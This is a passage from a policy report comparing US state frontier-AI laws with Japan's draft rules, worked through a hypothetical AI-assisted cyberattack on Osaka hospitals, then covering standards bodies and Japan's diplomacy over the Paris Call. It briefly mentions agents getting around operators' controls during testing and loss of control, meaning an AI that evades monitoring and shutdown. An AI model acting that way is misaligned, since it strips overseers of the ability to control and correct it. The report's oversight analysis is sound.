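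The administration would prefer one national policy to separate state laws. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) lists a December 2025 order on a national policy framework among the steps meant to reduce regulatory burdens. On 20 March 2026 the White House (2026) published the framework, which proposes overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulator. Only Congress could make that proposal law. New York's governor signed the final version of her state's law a week after the framework came out, and Illinois followed in July.

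If Congress cancelled the state laws without replacing them, the company would have almost no binding US duties specific to this model, and the Japanese draft would become the stricter regime. The Frontier Act would instead give Japan a single set of federal rules to match.

### From release to attack

In the timeline below, the company releases the model on 1 March 2027. On 1 June, attackers shut down the hospitals' systems by giving the model a goal and leaving it to work unsupervised. Sixty patients are seriously injured. On the morning of 3 June, the company learns of the injuries and finds in its logs that the attackers used its model.

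"Japan today" means the AI Promotion Act as of December 2026. The last column treats the November draft as if it were in force, though it cannot be by these dates because the government does not plan to submit a bill until 2027.

| Date | United States | Japan today | Japan under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Ownership statements in New York and Illinois; safety framework online for California and New York; early federal access to the model if the company volunteers | No duty; J-AISI can test only if the company agrees | No approval needed; safety measures to prepare |
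| 1 March: release | Transparency report for all three states | No duty; the guidelines are voluntary | Safety measures required if enough people in Japan use the model; number not set |
| End of March | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use, to three state offices | No duty | Not among the proposed duties |
| 20 May: staff close an account that was preparing an attack | No duty, because no harm has occurred | No duty | Possibly a report, if the law covers concrete risks; deadline not set |
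| 3 June, 09:00: the company links its model to the attack | State deadlines start | Officials can ask questions, with no penalty for silence | Duty to report serious harm; officials can demand answers |
| 4 June, 09:00 | 24 hours: warning to a suitable authority if lives are still in danger | Not set | Not set |
| 6 June, 09:00 | 72 hours: reports to New York and Illinois | Not set | Not set |
| 18 June | 15 days: report to California | Not set | Not set |
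| Later in 2027 | Attorneys general can sue over a missing report or a broken framework | Guidance and advice | Recommendation, then order; penalty for refusal, amount not set |
| 2028 | Framework and first audit in Illinois | No duty | No audit proposed |

California's 15-day deadline makes little difference to this company, because it must have its facts ready for New York and Illinois by 6 June, a Sunday, and can send California the same report. All three states ask for nearly the same short statement, covering the date, why the event qualifies, what happened, and whether it involved internal use. They also accept amended reports, so the company can file early and correct the details later.

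The 24-hour warning is the only American duty that might alert Japan directly. The company must warn an authority appropriate to the incident, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. For patients in Osaka, that would most naturally be the Japanese police, although the legislators were probably thinking of American agencies. Reports filed with the states are confidential. California can share them with its own officials and the federal government. New York may share them with "other governmental entities", according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, but it is unclear whether this includes foreign ones.

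After the attack, an American attorney general could sue the company at once if it had missed a deadline or ignored its own framework. Under the Japanese draft, the government could fine it only for refusing to answer or disobeying an order, not for weak safeguards. But Japan would require the safeguards themselves, while the states mostly require the company to write down its safeguards and follow them.

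### Why a serious attack might not count in America

The attack in the example meets the American definition of a critical safety incident only because of how it happened. The definition includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For a cyberattack, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. The three states use almost the same wording.

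The cyberattack part of the definition would not apply if the attackers had instead asked the model for attack code and run every step themselves, even with the same 60 injured patients. It also would not apply if the model had acted alone and injured 40. A lawyer could dispute whether it applies even in the original example, since the attackers chose the target and could have intervened.

The human oversight condition also applies to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it. It does not apply to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a model's expert-level assistance to a human is enough. The legislators may have thought that hackers have many other sources of help, but one of the Japanese government's main worries is criminals using a model as a skilled assistant. Its draft covers AI that could play a central part in a cyberattack,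 and the outline does not include a human oversight condition or specify a number of victims.

So the company could correctly conclude that it doesn't have to report to any U.S. state and still have to report to the Japanese government. An incident procedure that starts by checking the American definition would miss the Japanese requirement. The company should check Japan's rules separately, starting with whether anyone there suffered serious harm.

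### Documents that could serve both governments

| Document | In the United States | In Japan under the draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required | Evidence of safety measures, if officials accept it | Could serve both |
| Transparency report or system card | Required | Same, with test results in Japanese added | Could serve both |
| Incident report | Four offices in three states | The Japanese government | **Double duty** |
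| Summary of risks from internal use | Required, confidential | No proposed equivalent | American only |
| Answers to officials' questions | New York can add duties after an incident | Required, with a penalty for refusal | **Gap** in American records |
| Independent audit | Illinois from 2028; voluntary under the accord | No proposed equivalent | Could support the safety framework |
| Hiroshima Process report | Voluntary | Would count only if Japan accepted it | Could serve both |

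The framework and the system card are public, so J-AISI can read them without asking, but neither is likely to be sufficient. A company must list the languages its model supports, but the laws don't require it to test safeguards in each one. The invented company could name Japanese as a supported language on 1 March without checking whether the model refuses dangerous requests in Japanese.

Duplicate incident reporting would be easy to reduce. The states can already accept a report under equivalent federal rules in place of their own, though in New York the company must still send the state a copy, and in Illinois the federal rules must also require independent audits. None of these provisions covers a foreign report, so a Japanese filing could not replace an American one, but Japan could accept an American filing in place of its own. Japan's Cabinet Office has promised to consider the burden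 on global companies and to avoid duplicate procedures. If it adopted the four items the states require and the 72-hour deadline, the company could send one statement to four American offices and one Japanese office, then add the Japanese details afterwards. The main drawback is that Japan would have to keep its wider definition of harm, so some reports would still go only to Tokyo.

State law also allows a Japanese test before release. In California and Illinois, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so the company could let J-AISI examine the model in February without first publishing its transparency report. The test would still require the company's consent and compliance with any American export restriction.

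### If the company publishes the weights

If the company instead lets anyone download the model, it must still provide the same framework and transparency report, because California's definition of deployment includes making a model available for modification and copying. It must also still report incidents.

The company might never have anything to report, because the attackers would run the model on their own machines and the company would have no logs of their use. The 72 hours start when a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief, so without those facts they would never start. New York's lawmakers anticipated part of this problem. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the agreement behind the original signing, which would let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when reporting on a model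 that an unrelated party had modified.

A firm that fine-tuned the downloaded model would probably not count as a frontier developer under California law, because it would not have used 10^26 FLOP itself. If its changes removed the safeguards, possibly no one would have a duty to report.

Japan's draft would cover even less, because publishing a file probably doesn't count as an AI service. In this version of the example, the American company would still have to publish documents in the United States but might have no duties in Japan, and the hospitals would have nobody to question.

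### If the developer is smaller

If the company instead kept the weights private but had revenue of only $300 million last year, it would still be a frontier developer. It would have to publish the basic transparency report, report critical incidents by the same deadlines and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. It would not need a framework, quarterly summaries, an ownership statement or an audit. Davis Polk describes the same division in New York, where all frontier developers must produce transparency and incident reports.

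In all three states, the penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers. The smaller company would be legally required to report the Osaka attack within 72 hours but would face no fine under these laws if it did not. Every company under Japan's AI law is in a similar position today.

Japan's draft covers models based on their capability and use in Japan, with no exemption for low revenue, so the smaller company would have the same duties as the larger one and face the same penalties for refusing to answer. An American start-up with a very capable model could therefore face stricter enforcement in Japan than in California. The difference would be greater if it had trained an equally capable model with less than 10^26 FLOP, because no state's frontier law would apply. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to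 change the definitions. Basing them more on capability would bring the state closer to the Japanese draft.

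## How the two countries work in standards bodies

Japan and the United States made most of their AI commitments in talks with each other or within the G7, but each has one vote among dozens in the committees that write international technical standards. Standards are published documents that describe agreed ways of doing things, such as assessing the risks of an AI system. Companies follow them by choice unless a law or contract requires it.

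The main standards committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a subcommittee of the joint committee on information technology run by the standards organisations ISO and IEC. It first met in Beijing in April 2018. J-AISI and CAISI intend to work on industry standards under the 2025 deal, and SC 42 is where that work could become a text that other countries accept.

### How SC 42 makes a standard

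Countries join ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, through a national standards body. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, represents the United States, and the Japanese Industrial Standards Committee, which METI hosts, represents Japan. In September 2025 SC 42 had 49 voting members, 26 observers and more than 800 experts, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

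Each country usually has a mirror committee at home, where companies, researchers and officials agree on the national position. A standard then goes through five stages:

1. *Proposal.* A country or partner organisation suggests a project, often after a study of the need for it, and the members vote on whether to start.
2. *Working draft.* Experts from the interested countries write the text, and a project editor keeps it together.
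3. *Committee draft.* The national bodies comment. If they disagree too much, the editor prepares a second draft.
4. *Draft international standard.* This normally passes if two-thirds of the voting members that cast a vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. *Publication,* sometimes after another vote.

Outsiders can see little of the debate within ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the committee that develops AI standards. ISO requires a user account for access to working documents. The committee's decisions are easier to find, but members passed them unanimously unless otherwise noted, according to *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024).

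ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat. Wael Diab, an American, has chaired the committee from the start, and his term lasts until the end of 2027. ISO and IEC expect the chair and secretariat to be neutral, so these posts give the United States some influence over the agenda but no extra vote. Other countries lead most of the working groups.

| Group, as of September 2025 | Country of the leader |
|---|---|
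| Foundational standards, including management systems | Ireland |
| Data | United States |
| Trustworthiness | Ireland |
| Use cases and applications | Japan |
| Computing methods | China |
| Testing, with the software engineering committee | United Kingdom |
| Health, with ISO's health informatics committee | Japan |

Neither Japan nor the United States leads the groups on trustworthiness and testing, which matter most for frontier models. Japan's posts reflect its interest in applying AI. The health group, for example, is planning a risk management framework for health care software that is not a medical device. The framework might well cover the hospital's letter-writing tool.

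### ISO/IEC 42001, from Tokyo to publication

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to control its AI. It follows the approach of ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used information security standard, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025). Outside auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, but neither NIST nor the Japanese ministries offer certification for their own guidance.

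ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) keeps a record of the committee's meetings, which provides most of the early dates.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | Meeting in Tokyo, SC 42 sets up an advisory group on a management standard |
| April 2020 | It approves a study that justifies the project |
| October 2020 | It approves the project plan |
| April 2022 | The second committee draft is under discussion |
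| December 2023 | ISO and IEC publish the standard |
| July 2025 | They publish ISO/IEC 42006, the rules for bodies that certify companies |

The standard came out more than four years after the Tokyo meeting, and the rules for certifiers followed a year and a half later. Members had approved the project two years before ChatGPT's release.

Japan hosted the meeting where the work began, and a METI official gave the keynote. ANSI later credited the United States with leading the effort. The two countries' comments on the drafts are not public, so nobody outside the committee can tell which ones it accepted.

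If the firm behind the letter-writing tool had a certificate, the hospital in Osaka would know that an auditor had checked how the firm assigns responsibility and handles risks. The auditor does not test the tool, so the hospital would still not know how often the tool gets a drug dose wrong.

### Japan's comments on the NIST framework

The clearest record of what Japan's standards experts wanted is a letter sent to NIST on 28 April 2022, when the NIST AI RMF was still a first draft. In the letter, *Response to NIST Request for Public Comment*, Sugimura (2022) wrote as head of the Japanese mirror committee for SC 42. He worked at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), now one of J-AISI's partners. An NEC employee led the drafting, and one of the contributing experts came from Oracle Japan, a subsidiary of an American company.

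The committee made four main points:

- NIST should make clear where an organisation's general management ends and AI governance begins.
- Its terms should be "as compatible as possible" with ISO/IEC standards. The committee also asked whether the four functions could refer to six of them, including the draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It had taken the list from a European study on standards for the EU AI Act.
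- NIST should explain how to measure bias and accountability. "If we don't include methods, bias will follow us forever," the committee wrote, and it offered to join the discussion. Where measurement was impossible, it wanted a process that someone could verify.
- The framework should not become an excessive burden, for example by requiring a separate check of every project.

NIST's final framework drew on ISO/IEC documents for its definition of an AI system and for terms such as "reliability". NIST and others later linked the framework to ISO/IEC 42001 through crosswalks. Other commenters probably asked for the same things, so the letter alone does not prove Japanese influence. The final terms were close to what the committee had wanted, but it got less on measurement, which the two governments were still promising to work on in 2025.

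Influence through comments takes few resources and does not depend on relations between governments. NIST is now revising the framework, and the Japanese committee could comment again.

### Standards work on AI agents

CAISI launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three aims: industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, open-source protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agent security and identity. NIST also hopes to secure "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". It meets with industry, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines for companies to build on.

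The work on identity is the most specific so far. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes the principles NIST published on 27 October, after more than 600 people and organisations responded to a concept paper in February. Suppose the letter-writing tool could also book follow-up appointments. Under the principles, it would have its own identity in the hospital's computer system instead of using a doctor's password. It could reach only the records it needed, only for as long as it needed them, and the hospital could withdraw its access at any time. A person would have to approve risky steps, and the tool could not alter the log of its actions. NIST admits that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, and it plans to pass on what it learns to standards bodies.

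NIST also plans to adapt its general cyber incident guide for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. With the NSA and CISA, it has already issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that these include notifying the government and confirming containment before agents resume work. NIST held its workshop on the subject in May, so the practices took about half a year. An international standard would have taken several times as long, but only American agencies back these practices.

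In Japan, AIST does much of the comparable work. According to J-AISI, AIST is extending its guidelines on the quality of AI systems, writing new ones for generative AI, and trying to keep both consistent with the NIST playbook, ISO standards and the European standards for the EU AI Act. It translates ISO/IEC standards into Japanese national standards. It also works on functional safety, or whether a machine stays safe when a part or its software fails, which matters for the AI-controlled robots that METI is funding. The AI Guidelines for Business are already close to NIST's position on agents.

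In its September 2025 plans, AIST mentioned only "possible collaboration" with NIST. Japan and the United States signed their deal a month later, but no joint proposal from them to SC 42 has become public since. Agents would be a good subject for the first joint proposal, because the Japanese-led group on use cases expects to identify possible projects on agents within three years and NIST already has principles it could submit.

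### The San Francisco Declaration

The two countries have worked together more actively on the security of the AI supply chain, meaning the chips, materials, energy, ports and networks that AI depends on. On 15 November 2026 they signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, convened the meeting, and the State Department released the text. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains that Japan helped to found in December 2025.

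Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the declaration. The signatories affirm that economic security is fundamental to national security, and they describe two things that they want to protect together:

- *Sensitive technologies:* goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, if their theft or transfer would give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage. This would probably include the weights of a frontier model, although the declaration does not mention them.
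- *Critical infrastructure:* ports, transport, communications, energy and digital platforms whose disruption or hostile control would cause significant harm.

The declaration contains no technical requirements, deadlines or budget, and mentions neither J-AISI nor CAISI. The signatories resolve to set up working groups on five proposed subjects: pro-innovation policy, the adoption of AI, supply chain cooperation, secure hubs for supply chains, and the security and resilience of AI. In a group on the last subject, the two institutes could work on protecting model weights. A footnote explains that for some participants "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence, so the new American term did not stop anyone from signing.

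Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) described the supply chain declaration as a message to Beijing days before a US–China summit. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

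Bean writes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, though he considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. The declaration partly addresses the criticism that the initiative is unfocused, since it defines what the members want to protect, but it does not help anyone judge whether a model is safe.

### How much standards can do for frontier oversight

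The slow pace of standards work is the biggest obstacle. In April 2024 SC 42 allowed 36 months for a single amendment to its standard on AI terms (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). The *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024) listed 44 active projects, and a year later there were 61. In its latest plan, the testing group puts a document on systems that keep learning after release at least five years away. The Chinese-led group on computing methods lists a "potential AGI related topic" for the same period, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. By comparison, the attack-code score that J-AISI measured more than doubled between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. A numerical limit on hacking ability in an SC 42 standard would be obsolete before publication.

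Testing methods go out of date more slowly. In the International Network's 2024 pilot, three institutes got different scores from the same model until they aligned their software and settings. A standard specifying which settings testers should fix and report would have prevented this, and would still be useful for the next model. The Network issued testing guidance less than two years later. Its members could use the guidance at once and submit it to SC 42 later, so that companies and countries outside the Network would have a say in it.

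Standards are voluntary until a law refers to them. California requires large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but does not specify which ones. Japan's planned guidelines on its new duties could cite a standard and replace it when a better one appears. A frontier developer should not be able to use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof of adequate safeguards, for the same reason that a hospital could not use one to check whether an AI system gives wrong doses.

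The European Union has gone furthest in giving standards legal effect. A company that follows the official European standards for the AI Act is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards in their committee JTC 21. If its texts differ from SC 42's, Japanese and American companies that sell in Europe will have to satisfy both. The two committees cooperate, and they planned a joint vote on a series of documents on functional safety, one of AIST's subjects. EU countries also have the votes to shape SC 42 itself, as they made up 11 of the 22 voting members on an early list by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42.

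China has been a voting member of the committee since its early days, and Chinese engineers have led its group on computing methods throughout. CAISI's mandate to seek American dominance of international standards is hard to pursue in a committee where China has the same vote as the United States. Japan has less reason to object to China's presence, since Japanese companies build on Chinese models and would benefit if developers on both sides tested and documented their models in the same way. The US government may also see some value in common testing methods. In November 2026 Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would discuss sharing ways of testing advanced AI, according to VOA. DeepSeek would find it harder to dismiss a test method that China's own standards body had voted for than a CAISI evaluation, which it can reject as the work of a rival government.

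## How Japan chooses among US, European and British approaches

Japan can vote on technical standards one at a time, but it is harder to combine different ways of overseeing frontier developers. Japan has borrowed from the United States, where the government relies on developers' cooperation; the European Union (EU), which imposes duties by law; and Britain, which has a large testing institute but no general AI law. In November 2026, Japan did not join the six governments that signed a French-led declaration on AI safety, although its prime minister had just told the same meeting that loss of control over AI was a security problem.

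### American, European and British oversight

The American approach is voluntary at the federal level, for both CAISI's tests and the classified ones. The binding rules come from three states and mostly concern documents and incident reports.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. It must also run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission's AI Office supervises these duties and, unlike J-AISI or CAISI, can demand access to a model on the European market.

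The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million, more than 900 times the ¥100 million fine that Nikkei reported for Japan's planned amendment.

In Britain, by contrast, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised in January 2025 to test and understand AI before regulating it, according to TRT Global's *61 pays s'engagent pour une IA "ouverte", "inclusive" et "éthique"*. The British institute has about 200 staff and cannot compel developers to cooperate, but they do so partly because its testers are good. This voluntary arrangement is quick to set up, but a developer can withdraw and the US government can interrupt it.

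| | US, federal | EU | Britain | Japan, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties specific to frontier developers | None | Yes | None | In a draft |
| Which models | Those that companies submit | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Those that companies share | Threshold undecided |
| Officials' access to models | By agreement | On demand, for models on the EU market | By agreement | By agreement |
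| Maximum fine | None | 3% of turnover or €15 million | None | Undecided |

### What Japan took from each

Japan took much of its working vocabulary from the United States, through the crosswalks and the translation of the NIST framework. Japanese officials also looked at American state laws when considering deadlines for incident reports.

Europe's influence is harder to prove. In 2025 the Japanese government rejected the European approach when it passed an AI law without penalties. The planned amendment is closer to that approach. It would impose legal duties on providers of the most capable models, including foreign providers, and training computation is one possible measure for deciding which models are covered. But Japanese officials could have found most of these ideas in California or New York too. They have no plans to copy the part of the EU's law that regulates particular uses of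 AI, such as software for choosing job applicants, and would leave those uses to existing Japanese laws.

Japan modeled J-AISI largely on Britain's institute, including its target size. But Japan is drafting duties for developers while J-AISI is still learning to test their models, rather than following Starmer's order of testing first and regulating later.

### Japan's choices up to October 2026

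At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, Japan signed the closing statement, along with China, Australia and Canada, according to LB.ua's *США та Британія відмовились підписати комюніке саміту щодо ШІ в Парижі* (2025), a Ukrainian report based on The Guardian. The United States and Britain did not sign. The British government objected that the text was unclear about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Vice-President JD Vance attacked "excessive regulation" by the EU in his speech, according to Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025).

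Japan thus publicly parted from its main ally three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. It risked little. None of the priorities in the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which Canada's Prime Minister's Office released, would have required Japan to change a law. They include wider access to AI, sustainability and "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. The signatories also acknowledged the Hiroshima Process, which Japan wants other countries to adopt.

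Japan's contacts with European institutions are regular but not deep. Japan and the EU have had a Digital Partnership since 2022, under which ministers discuss AI among other subjects. J-AISI has worked with the EU's AI Office and the British institute mainly in the International Network's joint exercises, and it held its first bilateral technical workshop with South Korea.

Access to American models became more important in June 2026, when the US government stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. At the G7 summit in Evian, leaders discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use such models to defend themselves against cyberattacks, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. President Emmanuel Macron of France called the American restriction "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French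 AI in case cooperation broke down, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). Japan has the same reasons as France to worry, but it had obtained Mythos by asking Washington and has more to lose from a public quarrel.

At the United Nations in September, 20 countries called for stronger oversight of frontier AI and asked members to explore a new international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) names seven of the signatories, including Germany and Canada but not Japan. Trump told the General Assembly the same day that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI.

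### The G7 ministers' statement of October 2026

France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, wanted a high-level group to assess the most advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. The digital ministers discussed this on 20 October, and France then published a chair's statement. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the statement in detail.

The statement covers cyberattacks, misuse for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. Ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release. For the technical work, they looked to existing bodies, including the International Network, the standards organisations and the OECD, and to the Hiroshima reporting framework. The statement mentions the high-level group only as an option.

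The chair's statement was not an agreement among the G7 countries. Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, told the French Senate in November that the US government was not ready to join a common text and had asked the others to wait for its own assessment. UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relays Politico Europe, quotes her account and a White House official who thought the proposal was vague and feared unnecessary bureaucracy. France hopes to resume the talks in December.

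At the October meeting, Japan's communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, offered to cooperate with the G7 and the OECD on assessing risks and sharing information, to use the Hiroshima Process Friends Group to spread G7 values, and to work with like-minded and developing countries on trustworthy AI. His ministry's account of the remarks, as 春夏冬 summarises it, does not include a position on the high-level group. Japan would also find such a group awkward to staff, because the G7 already handles AI through separate channels for digital policy, cybersecurity, financial supervision and foreign affairs, which belong to different Japanese ministries.

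Eight days later, Takaichi and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, agreed in Tokyo to set up a Japan–Germany AI High-Level Dialogue and work together towards an AI summit in Japan, according to News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework*. Takaichi announced little beyond that. The same day, Japan's industry minister complained about EU plans to favour electric cars built in Europe, so AI may have been an easier subject for the two leaders.

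### The French-hosted meeting of 9 November

Macron brought together about 50 people in Paris and by video on 9 November 2026. The leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI and the researcher Yoshua Bengio also took part. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, noted that the French list of participants had no official EU representative.

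The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories made these main commitments:

- *Evaluation.* Governments, developers and researchers would build a common framework for assessing advanced models, drawing on the International Network. They would pay particular attention to cyberattacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and to loss of control. They would publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.
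- *Warnings.* They would strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, and consider a special mechanism for international cooperation. Governments would open confidential channels for whistleblowers.
- *Developers' duties.* Companies would disclose the known risks and limits of their models, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and have a way to shut them down.
- *Liability.* Policymakers would clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

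Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the declaration. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reproduces the full list of signatories from the Canadian prime minister's office, which also includes four civil society organisations and ten companies. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Japanese developer Sakana AI. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. Britain and Sierra Leone took part but did not sign.

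Japan did not sign the declaration, although Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* counted it as a signatory. According to elbalad.news, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara confirmed on 10 November that the government had decided not to sign because it did not want to prejudge any particular approach at this stage. ASCII.jp reports that he also said Japan's response was still under consideration. Macron's claim on social media that he had secured commitments "from everyone", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), was therefore too broad.

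Takaichi's remarks help explain the decision. She shared the goal of making frontier AI safe, but said that there could be various approaches to safety, including oversight, and that governments should discuss them further. She used "loss of control" in the sense ASCII.jp gives it, an AI system that evades human monitoring and shutdown and keeps running, so that people can hardly regain control. She promised closer cooperation on risk assessment and information-sharing, using J-AISI's expertise. Most of the Paris Call is about that kind of cooperation, so she can hardly have objected to its aims.

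Japan would have found some details of the Paris Call difficult to accept that week. The government was still drafting its own duties for developers, and its panel on liability for AI agents did not meet until 24 November. Macron had also told the newspaper Les Echos that France would back European regulation and push the Americans, the Canadians and others to do the same, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). He was talking partly about protecting children, but a Japanese official could reasonably have read the Paris Call as a first step towards European rules.

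Signing the French communiqué, however, would have created no legal duty. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the text but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the communiqué contains neither a timetable nor sanctions. Since neither joining nor staying out would have had much practical effect, Japan's choice suggests that the government cared about the political signal.

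### An AI summit and AI autonomy

Takaichi also told the French meeting that Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon. When she first announced the plan in December 2025, the government was aiming for 2028. It hoped to lead the discussion on trustworthy AI and attract companies, talent and investment, according to The Japan News' *Japan Aims to Host AI Summit in 2028 to Ensure Safety* (2025). It has not announced a new date.

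Japan may face competition from Britain, whose prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to put AI high on the agenda of its G20 presidency in 2027 and has offered the expertise of its institute, according to Libnanews. Japan could still use a summit to promote the Hiroshima Process, and in May 2026 it launched a cooperation plan with the OECD that includes trustworthy AI governance, according to Japan Today's *Japan, OECD strengthen ties*. But as host, Japan would have to decide whether to publish a closing statement that the United States refused to sign, as France did in 2025, or weaken it until Washington agreed.

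The government also wants to depend less on any one country or company for AI. Under a draft for its main security policy documents, Japan would aim to become the third AI power after the United States and China, with a leading role in the Indo-Pacific, according to UA.News' *Japan wants to become the world's third AI power*, which relays a Kyodo report. To reduce its dependence, the government would expand domestic development, especially of models that control machines, and cooperate with like-minded countries. It also plans to rehearse with businesses for crises in sectors such as food and energy.

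Japan is a long way from autonomy, since its companies still build on American and Chinese models. For the next few years, it can realistically hope for at most several suppliers instead of one, and enough expertise to check their products.

### Hedging, alignment or delay?

This record could reflect deliberate hedging between the powers, alignment with Washington, or delay while Japanese ministries disagree. The table shows how well each explanation fits Japan's main choices.

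| Japan's choice | Hedging | Alignment with Washington | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the Paris statement, February 2025 | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, October 2025 | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Agreed an AI dialogue with Germany, October 2026 | Fits | Neutral | Neutral |
| Stayed out of the Paris Call, November 2026 | Partly fits | Fits | Fits |
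| Drafted duties that would cover American developers, November 2026 | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |

Japan stayed out of the Paris Call, as the United States did, but its record as a whole does not fit a policy of alignment with Washington. Japan is writing penalties that could fall on OpenAI and Anthropic, which a government that simply followed Washington would not do. Both companies signed the Paris Call, so Japan would not have offended the largest American developers by joining. Le Hénanff's account of the G7 talks also implies that the other six members, including Japan, would have accepted a joint statement. American pressure may have played a part in November. Bessent, who had promised Japan access to Mythos in May, was at the meeting, but there is no public evidence that he or anyone else asked Tokyo not to sign.

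A shortage of time and an unfinished law are the best explanation for the November decision, and a sufficient one. According to Jiji Press, Kihara said France sent the invitation only in the second half of the previous week. That left officials a few days to clear a text that touched on cybersecurity, liability and diplomacy. Takaichi also had a reason to attend whether or not the text was ready, because critics had attacked her for missing a video call of G7 leaders on 2 October. Nothing on the public record shows that ministries disagreed. However, the short notice and the unfinished law do not explain why Japan is not known to have joined in the weeks since, although the Paris Call remains open to new signatories.

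Hedging best describes Japan's approach over the whole period, though the word suggests more planning than there is evidence for. Japan readily signs general statements and makes separate arrangements with the United States, India, Germany and the OECD, adapting the language to each. It becomes cautious when a text might commit it to one approach to oversight. This has kept its options open and preserved its access to American AI models, but has left it with little say in texts that others write, such as the Paris Call.

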